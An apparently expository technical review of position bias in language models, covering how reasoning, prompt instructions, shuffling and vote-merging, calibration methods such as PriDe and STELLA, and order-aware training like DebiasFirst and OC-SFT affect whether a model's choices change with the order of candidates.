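A model that must answer immediately makes its choice with its first token. Chain-of-thought prompting, usually with a line such as "Let's think step by step", gets the model to write out its reasoning first. Developers train reasoning models, also called thinking models, to do this at length by default. Either way, the model can compare the candidates explicitly before choosing one, for example by checking whether any applicant lacks a licence.

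In the two-way choice model, reasoning could make answers more stable by reducing *c*, the bias toward the first option, or by increasing *d*, the difference in quality that the language model detects, without changing *c*. Increasing *d* only works if there is a difference to find. Working through a sum can show that one answer is wrong, for example, but reasoning won't find a difference in quality between two equally good hotels.

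Reasoning could also make position bias worse. The model reasons after reading the candidates in one particular order, so whatever makes it favour a position can also affect its reasoning. Its final answer then depends on that reasoning, and arguing at length for a candidate it favoured early on may strengthen the preference.

### Questions with a right answer

In their MMLU test, Li and colleagues moved the right answer from "(A)" to "(D)". They ran the test with and without the "step by step" line. The table shows the gap, in points, between accuracy at the best and worst positions.

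| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap in six of the eight models. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, reasoning shrank the gap in seven, but GPT-5.2's grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Large gaps remained in other languages despite the step-by-step prompt, including 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3-32B in Arabic.

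Thinking mode worked better. Li and colleagues call thinking models nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias to remove. Thinking also evened out DeepSeek-V3.2's results across positions when the answer was in one of 20 documents. In about two thirds of the 65 questions where it helped, the thinking version had reconciled contradictory documents or picked out the relevant one, and this kind of explicit comparison should help.

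These gaps compare average accuracies, so they are weak evidence of whether individual answers stay the same. If a model gets 80% of questions right at each of four positions, the gap is zero, but the share it gets right at all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

Accuracy does put a ceiling on order sensitivity, however. An answer can change between two orders only if at least one of the two answers is wrong. If accuracy is *p* under both orders, then

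$$\text{flip rate} \le 2(1 - p)$$

A model that is 70% accurate in each of two orders could change up to 60% of its answers when the order changes, but one that is 95% accurate in each could change at most 10%. Raising accuracy enough therefore makes a model consistent, even if its preference for a position doesn't change.

Built-in reasoning seems to reduce position bias in DeepSeek-R1. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared it with DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without built-in reasoning, on ten-option exam questions. In chemistry, DeepSeek-V3 got 57% right when the right answer came first and 37% when it came last. DeepSeek-R1 got 92% and 91%, and position can have little effect when a model answers nearly every question correctly.

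### Judgments and preferences

In the same study, both models judged pairs of answers that people had already compared. The table shows how many points more accurate each model was when the better answer came second instead of first.

| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | 54 | 25 |
| Orca-DPO | 32 | 11 |
| Py-DPO | 32 | 3 |
| Truthy-DPO | 20 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models prefer later answers. DeepSeek-R1 does in these tests, but the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3's preference is about three times as strong on average, so this is poor evidence that reasoning creates the bias. Reasoning may well have reduced the bias, although the two models differ in other ways too. Llama 3.3 70B's preference changed direction in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On Emerton-DPO, the ordinary model was 25 points more accurate when the better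 answer came first, while the trained version was 11 points more accurate when the better answer came second.

DeepSeek-R1's weaker bias did not make it more consistent. Across the four datasets, moving the better answer to a fixed place left 82% of its verdicts unchanged on average, compared with 85% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the changed verdicts must be noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, but these results show no sign that reasoning made individual verdicts steadier.

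Text that only looks like reasoning can also change a model's verdict. When Wang and colleagues inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between two answers, the DeepSeek models shifted toward the second. The team suspects that the models learned this from training examples in which a conclusion follows deliberation. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern, so the weakness isn't specific to reasoning models.

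*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports the evidence least favourable to reasoning. Models chose between two investment portfolios, "A" and "B", each with an expected return and a measure of risk. Buchanan and Foster first tested seven open models without reasoning, showing each pair in both orders. Position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both measures. It did so in 14% of those where one portfolio offered a higher return at higher risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were equally attractive according to the model's estimated preferences.

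They then told four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The pull below is *c*, in log-odds, and the percentages follow from it.

| Model | Pull of first place, direct | Pull of first place, with reasoning | Picks first of two equal options, direct | Picks first of two equal options, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 54% | 93% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 59% | 82% |
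| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to risk and return, but not by enough to offset the larger pull of position. Relative to each model's sensitivity to the portfolios, the effect of position grew about 3.2-fold for Llama, 2.9-fold for Gemma and 1.6-fold for Ministral. For Qwen, it almost doubled in size and changed direction.

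The reversal in Qwen deserves less weight than the other results. Without reasoning, Qwen's pull was already −0.97 on a different, random selection of portfolios, so the direction of the pull depends on which pairs the test includes. The letter labels also stayed with the positions, so the estimates mix position bias with label bias. These are small models reasoning on request, and the result may not carry over to large ones trained to reason at length. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the written reasoning may rationalise a preference for a position, but the estimates alone can't show that.

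### Does longer reasoning cause more bias?

Comparing cases of long and short reasoning can't show whether reasoning for longer would make a reasoning model more or less biased, because hard questions could cause both long reasoning and unstable answers.

The judge in the earlier example had a pull of 0.8 toward first place. It chose the first answer in both orders 4% of the time when one answer was far better, and 48% of the time when the two were equal. If that judge reasoned briefly about the clear cases and at length about the equal ones, its bias would seem to grow with the length of its reasoning, even though length had no effect.

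Research on other problems gives good reason to take this possibility seriously. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that reasoning models form a guess as soon as they read a question, and reason excessively when their later reasoning contradicts it. Long reasoning can therefore result from a conflict with the model's first guess. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when models' values distorted their numerical estimates, longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But the models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side their values disfavored, so the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning prevents bias.

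A tester can get better evidence than a correlation by stopping the model at several points in its reasoning, having it answer from each, and comparing the answers. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this technique to track how accuracy and commitment to an answer develop as the model reasons. If the question and the order of its options stay fixed, a difference between two stopping points reflects the reasoning written in between, apart from noise, and can't be due to one question being harder than another.

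Applied to position bias, such a test could show that the text up to the later stopping point changes the answer. That text includes any leaning toward an option that the model has already written down. The test could not show what would happen if a developer gave the model a larger reasoning budget, because the model might then write something different from the beginning.

Two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Buchanan and Foster, avoid the problem of difficulty in another way, by giving models the same tasks with and without reasoning, but they get opposite results. The type of task probably explains part of the difference, since an exam question has a right answer for reasoning to find and a choice of portfolio often doesn't. But the two studies also used different models and measured different things, so this explanation should be tested directly by giving the same models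 both types of task.

### Telling the model to ignore order

Telling the model to ignore position is the easiest remedy to try. In the ACES shopping experiment, Allouah and colleagues added the line "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and listed what the agent should consider instead, such as price and ratings. The original web-page prompt had already told agents to assess every product and explain their reasoning before buying, yet position still had a strong effect.

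Another version of the prompt also said that the user was price sensitive. The table, calculated from the coefficients for late September 2025, shows how much more a product could cost in the top row than in the bottom row and still sell equally well.

| Model | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
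| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The instruction to ignore position left most of the advantage in place for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. Allouah and colleagues report no statistically significant change in position effects for either model, which seems to understate the change for Claude Sonnet 4. Its top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three standard errors, so the improvement is probably real but far too small to solve the problem.

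In tests by Wang and colleagues, instructions did not reduce the bias in judges either. They told five models to "Pay equal attention to all options, no matter where they appear", along with advice on three other biases. On Truthy-DPO, the difference in average accuracy between the two positions rose from 4 points to 6. In chemistry, the difference in accuracy between having the right answer first and last rose from 8 points to 9. A more general request to reflect on possible bias raised these differences to 9 and 10 points.

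Worked examples of unbiased judging halved the accuracy gap between the two positions in chemistry to 4 points, but only because accuracy fell by 5 points when the right answer came first and by 1 point when it came last. This is not an improvement, because the judges became less accurate in both positions. The example for position bias also fit the problem poorly, since it taught the judges to resist a misleading hint about the first option, and ordinary position bias occurs without one.

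In ACES, mentioning the user's price sensitivity in the prompt reduced position bias far more than an instruction to ignore position did. It also made the agents give much more weight to price differences. When GPT-4.1 received the products as a plain JSON list, its preference for the first product over the last was 1.078 in log-odds. This fell to 0.743 with the instruction to ignore position, and to 0.044, indistinguishable from zero, when the prompt mentioned price sensitivity.

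A clear criterion gives the model a reason to prefer one product, but changes which products it buys. On the web page, Claude Sonnet 4 gave ratings less than half their original weight when the prompt described a price-sensitive user. For a shopper who cares more about quality, giving ratings so little weight could be a worse mistake than favouring the top row.

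## What can be fixed without changing the model?

A developer who can't retrain a model can run it several times on the same question, with the candidates in different orders, and combine the answers. This makes decisions steadier, though each extra run adds computation. Correcting a single answer for the model's usual bias toward certain positions takes much less computation, but it doesn't remove order effects that vary from question to question.

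### Swapping two candidates

Two candidates have only two orders, so a program can try both. A common rule is to declare a tie if the verdicts conflict. *LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's probabilities, averaging the log-odds in favour of candidate A over the two orders. As in the swap test, this cancels the pull of the first position and leaves the difference in quality. It works even if the pull differs between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair.

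Zeng and colleagues had seven models compare passages for a standard set of web queries, then used the results to sort 100 passages per query. Averaging the log-odds improved nDCG@10 for every model, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, with no more calls than the tie rule needs. They also tried adding a worked example to the prompt, showing the same two passages in both orders. On its own, the example raised Mixtral-8x7B's score by 5.0 points but lowered the scores of Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B by almost a point each.

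Swapping the order of each pair can't stop a model from preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such cycles are rare. Llama-3-8B produced about 29 per query, out of 161,700 possible sets of three passages. About 6,180 other sets were inconsistent because they contained at least one tie, meaning a pair for which the model's verdict changed with the order.

Cycles and ties matter because a sorting program doesn't compare every pair, so its result can depend on the order the passages start in. Before averaging, Llama-3-8B with bubblesort scored 65.4 when the passages started in the retriever's order and 41.5 when they started in reverse. The score fell because bubblesort compares only neighbours, so a single wrong verdict can stop a good passage from moving up. With heapsort, which makes different comparisons, the score fell only from 68.5 to 65.9. Comparing every pair in both orders and adding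 up the scores would remove this dependence, but it takes 9,900 calls for 100 passages.

### Merging several shuffles

For longer lists, a program can shuffle the candidates, ask the model for a ranking, repeat this a few times and merge the results. In 2023, Hou and colleagues used this method, which they call bootstrapping, for recommendations. The usual way to merge the rankings is the Borda count, which gives *K* points to the first of *K* candidates, *K* − 1 to the second and so on, then adds up each candidate's points.

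An example from Tang and colleagues has three passages for the query "what are shrews?" One describes shrews as mole-like mammals (M), one explains that they find prey with their noses (N), and one mentions that cats hunt them (C). The correct order is MNC. Suppose three prompts with the passages shuffled produce the rankings NCM, MCN and MNC. The Borda count gives a passage 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, so M has 7, N has 6 and C has 5. The merged ranking is therefore MNC, which is correct even though two of the three rankings were wrong.

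Permutation self-consistency, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, merges the same samples differently. It looks for the ranking σ with the smallest total distance to the *m* samples:

$$\bar{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d(\hat{\sigma}_i, \sigma)$$

The distance *d* is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. With three passages, it is easy to check all six possible rankings.

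| Ranking | Distance to NCM | Distance to MCN | Distance to MNC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNC | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| MCN | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| NMC | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| NCM | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| CMN | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| CNM | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The two methods agree here, but not always. If three of five prompts produce MNC and two produce NCM, the Borda count puts N first, with 12 points to M's 11. Permutation self-consistency puts M first, because three of the five rankings have M above N. Checking every possible ranking of 20 passages is impractical, so programs use faster algorithms, some of them approximate.

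Merging the rankings from 20 shuffles raised GPT-4's nDCG@10 on lists of 20 passages from 60.9 to 64.9, and GPT-3.5's from 61.0 to 61.5. Five shuffles achieved 67% of the full gain on average, and shuffles beyond the tenth added little. The merging rule mattered less, as a simpler rule that scores each candidate by the sum of 1/(60 + rank) achieved 93.5% of the gain. RankVicuna, a reranker trained on shuffled lists, gained up to 1.9 points on some tests and lost up to 0.7 on others.

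Tang and colleagues also prove that the merged ranking converges on the true one as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that each answer gets some of the pairs right and orders the rest at random, so that every pair is right more often than wrong. Real mistakes may not be random. If a model prefers long passages, it will prefer them in every order, and the merged ranking will converge on a wrong one. In terms of the earlier split, shuffling averages out δ, the effect of order, but leaves μ, the model's average judgment, unchanged.

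### Why a sample of orders is not exact

Averaging a candidate's score over every possible order gives

$$\bar{s}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{K!} \sum_{\pi} s(a \mid x, \pi)$$

Averaging the model's outputs over every possible ordering of the candidates makes the result exactly independent of input order, because reordering the input doesn't change which terms are averaged. However, this takes 24 calls for four candidates and more than 3.6 million for ten.

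Averaging scores over random shuffles of the candidates leaves some error because each run samples different orders. If order typically shifts the gap between two candidates' scores by 0.4, averaging over eight shuffles reduces that shift to 0.4/√8, or 0.14, so candidates whose scores are closer than this can still change places between runs. Halving the remaining error takes four times as many calls.

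A point in Liu and colleagues' appendix implies that a small set of orders gives an invariant answer if the program builds those orders from a standard listing of the candidates instead of the order in which they arrived. For example, the program could sort the candidates alphabetically and then apply the same eight shuffles every time. Even a single call is invariant if the candidates are sorted alphabetically first. The result is repeatable but still biased, because the same candidates get the favoured places every time, as happens when applicants are sorted by surname.

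Rotation balances positions with fewer queries. A program moves the first candidate to the end and asks the model again until it has used all *K* rotated orders, which form the Latin square from the section on measurement. This cancels any constant bonus for a position, but it also keeps most neighbours together. If B starts directly after A in a list of ten, it stays there in nine of the ten orders, whereas random shuffles put it there about one time in ten. If B gains from following A, rotation preserves nearly all of that advantage. Starting from another order changes the neighbours and may change the answer.

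### Asking smaller questions

A program can also break the ranking into smaller tasks. Bito and colleagues ask the model to recommend one film, remove it from the list, and repeat until none are left. With 30 films, this raised the average Kendall's tau between shuffled runs of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.51 to 0.78, compared with 0.68 when rankings from three shuffles were merged by Borda count.

The effect on quality was mixed. The share of a user's three favourite candidates that reached the top five rose from 43% to 50% for films but fell from 53% to 44% for books. Picking five at a time from 20 films cuts the calls from 20 to four but halves the gain in stability. Tau was 0.59 for an ordinary ranking, 0.67 when the model picked five at a time, and 0.75 when it picked one at a time.

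A later version of the method also reshuffles the remaining candidates before each pick. A film that starts in a bad position then gets a new one each round, so it is less likely to be passed over repeatedly because of its position. But the first pick still comes from one call with the candidates in one order, so repeated selection helps little when only the winner is needed.

Staged selection works like a knockout tournament. The program splits the list into small groups, the model picks one candidate from each, and the winners go into new groups until one is left. Lin and colleagues compared this method with shuffling, using lists of 160 passages, only one of which was right. In their version of shuffling, the model picks a winner from each of several shuffled copies of the full list and, if the winners differ, makes a final choice among them.

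| Llama-3.1-8B, 160 passages | Accuracy | Calls per question | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 57.5% | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| Groups | 71.0% | 42 | 6.0 |

Lin and colleagues summarise the gain as roughly 20 points for both methods, on this task and on medical diagnosis, though grouping gained only 13.5 points in this comparison. The figure for shuffling is also uncertain. When they repeated the shuffling test with five random seeds, apparently on the same task with the same model and list length, average accuracy was 54.4%, which is lower than the single call's accuracy in the table, and they don't explain the difference.

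Grouping took more calls but less time, because its prompts are short and many can run at once. With groups of five, 160 candidates need 32 + 7 + 2 + 1 = 42 calls. Together these calls contain only about 200 candidate texts, while each shuffled copy contains all 160. However, an early mistake can't be undone. If the right passage has a 95% chance of winning each group, it has an 81% chance of winning all four rounds. The groups also depend on the input order, and position can still bias the choice within each one.

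### Filtering, then rotating

Huang and colleagues designed a method called Runoff that completely removes the dependence on input order. The model first scores each candidate on its own. The program then shortlists the top candidates, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold. Finally, it rotates the shortlist through every position and averages the results.

Rotating the candidates does not by itself make the result independent of their input order, because the rotations depend on the starting order. In this method, the filter assesses each candidate separately and the shortlist always starts in the same order, so the model receives the same prompts whatever order the candidates arrive in. Neighbouring candidates can still affect how the model judges each other, but the effect is the same every time.

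Huang and colleagues tested Runoff and AnyJev on Torchcast 12B, an open decision model. AnyJev rotates the full list and corrects for the model's average preference for each position. Shuffling the input changed 15.6% of the model's ordinary answers, 5.4% of AnyJev's and none of Runoff's. AnyJev was slightly more accurate than Runoff, at 73.3% compared with 72.2%, and the model on its own scored 70.2%.

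Like all pointwise scoring, the filter scores each item without comparing it to the others. In the earlier example of finding the tool with the median fee, it may well discard that tool, because the median can't be identified without the other fees.

### Calibration

All of these methods need extra calls for every question. Calibration estimates the model's preferences once and then corrects ordinary single answers. PriDe, from Zheng and colleagues, assumes that the probability of choosing position *k* is a product of two parts:

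$$P_{\text{observed}}(k) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(k) \times P_{\text{content}}(\text{candidate at } k)$$

PriDe estimates the prior by rotating the candidates in about 5% of the questions through all the positions and averaging the log-probability of each position. Each candidate appears once in every position, so the content adds the same amount to each average, and the remaining differences are the prior. For all other questions, PriDe calls the model once and divides each position's probability by its prior.

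For example, suppose the prior is 0.6 for the first of two positions and 0.4 for the second, and the model gives the first candidate a probability of 0.55. Dividing each candidate's probability by the prior for its position gives 0.55/0.6 = 0.92 for the first and 0.45/0.4 = 1.13 for the second, so the second candidate wins. With four options, PriDe averages only 1.15 model calls per question. It doesn't require the right answers, and it corrects for label bias and position bias together, because the label "A" normally comes first.

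Zheng and colleagues tested PriDe in 2023 on 20 models, many of which had a strong preference for certain answer letters. PriDe reduced the bias more than using the same number of extra calls to rotate the answer options in a fraction of the questions. Priors estimated from one exam subject also worked reasonably well on others, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

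The limits of this approach become clear if the effect of order has two parts:

$$s(a \mid x, \pi) = \mu(a, x) + c_k + e(a, x, \pi)$$

Here *c<sub>k</sub>* is the general preference for position *k*, and *e* is the part that depends on the question and on the whole order. PriDe subtracts an estimate of *c<sub>k</sub>*. Suppose first place adds 0.5 to a candidate's score on half of the questions and subtracts 0.5 on the other half. The average effect is zero, so PriDe changes nothing, and order still decides all the close cases. No correction that depends only on position can do better, because the correction needed is positive on some questions and negative on others.

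STELLA, a calibration method for recommendations, combines a record of the model's past mistakes with repeated shuffling. Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Stable Recommender Systems*, first put items that users were known to like at every position in test lists. This gave them a table in which *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability that the model picks position *j* when the right item is at position *i*. For a new list, STELLA starts by treating every candidate as equally likely to be the right one. When the model picks position *y*, the probability of the candidate at position *i* becomes

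$$p_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{p(i)\, T_{iy}}{\sum_j p(j)\, T_{jy}}$$

Suppose the model picks first place 60% of the time when the right book is there, and 40% of the time when it isn't. For third place, the figures are 40% and 20%. In a list of three, a pick of the first book raises that book's probability of being the right one from 33% to 43%, but a pick of the third raises it to 50%, because the model seldom picks third place when the right book is elsewhere. STELLA shuffles the list and updates the probabilities up to ten times, stopping sooner if they settle.

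With GPT-3.5, STELLA picked the right book 32.4% of the time, compared with 29.2% for an average single call and 26.5% for three shuffles merged by Borda count. Ma and colleagues tested 200 users per dataset, so a 3-point gap could be due to chance, but STELLA also did better on films, music and news.

### Eight methods on one model

The methods are hard to compare from these results because the models and tasks differ. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at Cornell tested eight methods on a single decision model, built from Qwen3-1.7B and trained on about 891,000 examples. The seven test datasets cover exams, sorting customers' requests, and choosing actions on websites, with 4 to 151 options per question. The table shows the five methods that don't involve retraining or redesigning the model. Rotation has no overall average because testing it on the two datasets with the longest lists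 would have taken too much computation. The gap is the difference between average and worst-case accuracy, in points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 67.9% | 10.4 |
| PriDe | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| A separate temperature for each position | 68.0% | 10.4 |
| Two shuffles | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Four shuffles | 68.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight shuffles | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Filter, then rotate | 68.5% | 0 |

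The filtered method is Runoff, and it processed 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single call.

PriDe widened the gap, mostly on the datasets with few questions and long lists. CLINC150 had 200 test questions, so PriDe used only ten questions to estimate preferences for 151 positions, and the gap grew from 10.7 to 16.9 points. On MMLU, where PriDe had about 95 questions for four positions, the gap hardly changed (9.1 to 9.3). The temperature method, which rescales the probabilities at each position, didn't narrow the gap even though it learned from labelled answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of this model's sensitivity is specific to the question.

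That conclusion may not hold for every model. Liu and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over all positions in the training data, so their model was unlikely to develop a general preference for PriDe to remove. PriDe could still help with a model that consistently favours one letter or position, as the models in the 2023 tests did.

The results for rotation are consistent with the concern that it leaves most candidates next to the same neighbours. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points and eight random shuffles left 7.8. On MASSIVE, 60 rotations left 3.9 points and eight shuffles left 2.8. For lists of more than about eight candidates, a few random shuffles therefore reduce the gap more than a full set of rotations and need fewer model calls.

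### The best recommendations or the steadiest?

*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* compares four methods on lists of 25 films or books, using three open models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on films. The hit rate is the share of lists in which a film the user later watched ranked in the top five.

| Method | Hit rate | Kendall's tau between runs | Calls per list |
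|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 55.6% | 0.64 | 1 |
| Three shuffles, Borda count | 54.8% | 0.75 | 3 |
| STELLA | 59.2% | 0.12 | up to 10 |
| Repeated selection | 56.3% | 0.83 | 25 |

STELLA, the calibration method mentioned earlier, flattened exposure by position. It had the highest hit rate but the least consistent rankings for all three models, on both films and books. Repeated selection had the most consistent rankings in every case, and it also flattened exposure in the one setting where the paper charts it.

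The contrast probably arises because STELLA gets only the model's top pick from each shuffle. After ten shuffles, at least 15 of the 25 films have never been picked, and their order depends largely on the positions they were shown in. The top of the list can therefore be good while the rest is close to random. That may be acceptable for a page that shows five films, but it would be a poor way to rank 25 job applicants, each of whom might ask why they were placed below someone else.

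STELLA also needs a setup step that the table leaves out. The paper uses up to 150 test lists, tries the right item in all 25 positions, and repeats each placement five times, which can add up to 18,750 calls before the first recommendation. A developer would have to repeat this setup after changing models.

### Comparing the costs

The number of calls can be misleading, because some calls contain the whole list and others only two candidates. Some calls also can't start until earlier ones finish. The table shows what each method requires for a list of 20, assuming that a filter keeps four candidates. The last column doesn't account for noise.

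| Method | Calls | Candidate texts processed | Rounds in sequence | Exactly order-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, with or without PriDe | 1 | 20 | 1 | No |
| Groups of five | 5 | 24 | 2 | No |
| Filter, then rotate | 24 | 36 | 2 | Yes |
| Eight shuffles | 8 | 160 | 1 | No |
| Repeated selection | 20 | 210 | 20 | No |
| All rotations | 20 | 400 | 1 | No |
| Every pair in both orders | 380 | 760 | 1 | Yes |

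Repeated selection keeps a user waiting longest because its rounds must run one after another. Eight shuffles can run in parallel if there is enough hardware. On a single graphics card, Liu and colleagues measured typical times on MMLU-Pro of 36 milliseconds for a single call, 81 for eight shuffles, and 138 for the filtered method.

Every call also repeats the question and any other shared text, so methods that make many small calls lose their advantage when that text is long. When the questions were about long documents, a single call took 0.4 seconds, eight shuffles took 3.3 seconds, and the filtered method took 4.2 seconds.

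Filtering keeps computation time low only if few options get through. With Qwen3-8B and 20 options, Huang and colleagues found that Runoff took 77 milliseconds and AnyJev 308, because only about four candidates got through the filter. In the Cornell test on CLINC150, about 97 of the 151 options got through on average, and a typical question took 2.8 seconds instead of 0.04.

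## Can a model be trained or built so that order does not matter?

Training can make a model less sensitive to order, but only its design can guarantee that order has no effect. Liu and colleagues compared decision models and found that training on reshuffled options narrowed the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to about 9.5. Tree attention, a design that keeps the options apart inside the model, eliminated the gap at the same average accuracy. However, this design gives the model less opportunity to compare the options, which some tasks require.

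Both approaches require access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted model can only look for a provider that has used one of them.

### Training on shuffled lists

If the right candidate is equally likely to appear anywhere in the training lists, favouring a position does not help a model find it. The training data for RankVicuna and RankZephyr, two open rerankers from 2023, therefore also includes shuffled lists.

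How much shuffling helps depends on how uneven the original lists are. It helped a great deal with the MS MARCO training lists, where relevant passages cluster near the top. Liu and colleagues had less to gain because the right answers in their training data were already spread evenly over all positions. Their baseline model, which went through the data once, had a gap of 10.4 points. Two passes, with a new order for every question each time, reduced the gap to 9.8 points, and four passes reduced it to 9.5.

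These figures understate the effect of the new orders, because repeating the data is itself harmful. When the team repeated the data four times without changing the orders, the gap grew to 14.2 points. With the same amount of training, new orders made the gap a third smaller. Repetition also seems to cause overfitting. On the three datasets that contributed no training examples, average accuracy fell from 59.5% after one pass to 57.1% after four, even with new orders.

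Shuffling can't cover every order, since four passes show the model only four orders of each question. Ordinary training also scores each answer separately, so it doesn't directly penalise the model for changing its answer when the order changes.

### Balanced lists and weighted errors

DebiasFirst, the reranker from *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, improves on random shuffling in two ways. The first is to balance where each passage appears across the training lists. For each query, a program shuffles the passages once, cuts the list into equal groups and rotates the groups to produce several training lists. With 20 passages in four groups of five, a passage that starts in place 3 also appears in places 8, 13 and 18, whereas independent random shuffles could leave it near the top every time.

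DebiasFirst also weights the training errors by inverse propensities, an idea from research on clicks. In that research, a propensity is the probability that a user looked at a result. In DebiasFirst, it measures how often a reranker moves a passage from a given input position to a given output position. The team estimated these propensities with First, the reranker on which DebiasFirst builds, by shuffling the 20 passages for each of 3,000 queries ten times and recording where First put them in the resulting 30,000 lists. If First ignored input order, all 400 combinations of input and output position would be about equally common.

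Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the model's score for passage *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* its correct rank, and *ω<sub>i</sub>* the propensity of moving from its input position to that rank. The ranking part of the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \frac{\log\left(1 + e^{f_j - f_i}\right)}{(r_i + r_j)\,\omega_i\,\omega_j}$$

The numerator is small when the better passage, *i*, has a much higher score than *j*. Dividing by the propensities gives more weight to moves that the reranker rarely makes. Suppose First is four times as likely to move a passage to the top when it starts in place 1 as when it starts in place 20. If the other terms are equal, an error on the best passage counts four times as much when that passage starts in place 20 as when it starts in place 1.

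In click data, dividing by the propensity recovers the true relevance on average. The weights don't have that justification here, because the correct ranks don't depend on what First did. They only make training emphasise the moves that are difficult for the model.

The table shows average nDCG@10 on ten datasets from BEIR, a collection of search tests from different fields.

| Reranker | Retriever's order | Shuffled order |
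|---|---|---|
| ListT5 | 49.1 | 48.8 |
| RankZephyr | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| First | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| DebiasFirst, balanced lists only | 51.9 | 51.9 |
| DebiasFirst, weighting without balanced lists | 52.5 | 51.9 |
| DebiasFirst, both | 52.4 | 52.0 |

Shuffling the input lowers First's score by 1.8 points and DebiasFirst's by 0.4. Balancing the lists or using the propensities achieves nearly all of this improvement on its own, so a developer could reasonably balance the lists and skip the propensities. The paper describes First as having no remedy for position bias, but First's averages are identical to those of a version trained with random shuffling. DebiasFirst therefore probably improves on random shuffling, which is more impressive than improving on no remedy.

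DebiasFirst is still somewhat sensitive to input order, since merging its rankings from several shuffles improved the results. It needed fewer shuffles than First to reach its best score, four instead of six on one set of queries and six instead of eight on another. All the tests used lists of 20, so the method may work less well on longer ones. Stable average scores also don't show that individual rankings stay the same when the input order changes.

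### Penalising disagreement

Frohmann and colleagues include disagreement between orders in the training loss. Their method, order-consistency fine-tuning (OC-SFT), shows the model the same passages in two random orders at each step. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the two scores for a passage, *s̄* their average, and *y* the target score, which comes from a teacher model. The loss for that passage is

$$(s_1 - y)^2 + \lambda \cdot \frac{(s_1 - \bar{s})^2 + (s_2 - \bar{s})^2}{2}$$

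where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the passage scores 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, each score is 0.1 from the average and the penalty is 0.01λ.

Ordinary training on shuffled lists already discourages disagreement to some extent. Let μ be the average of a passage's score over all orders and *V* its variance. For two independent random orders, the expected losses are

$$\text{ordinary: } (\mu - y)^2 + V \qquad\quad \text{OC-SFT: } (\mu - y)^2 + \left(1 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)V$$

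The penalty therefore raises the loss when scores change with order, without changing the target for the average score. The first term is essential because a model that gave every passage 0.5 would be perfectly consistent. Frohmann and colleagues found that training on the penalty alone produces a consistent model that ignores relevance.

Of the five rerankers with similar nDCG@10, the one trained with OC-SFT was the most consistent, with an overlap of 0.84 between the passages it selected before and after a shuffle. When another model answered questions from the top passages, reordering changed its answer 12.5% of the time with OC-SFT, compared with 14.9% to 16.4% for three other training methods that take order into account. A single call to the trained reranker also selected passages more consistently than averaging ten shuffles with an untrained model.

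This is worthwhile for a busy system because it roughly doubles the compute for each training step but adds none when the model is used. It reduces the effect of order but does not remove it, and more than a tenth of the answers still changed. Even a small change in score can lead to a different decision when the system applies a threshold.

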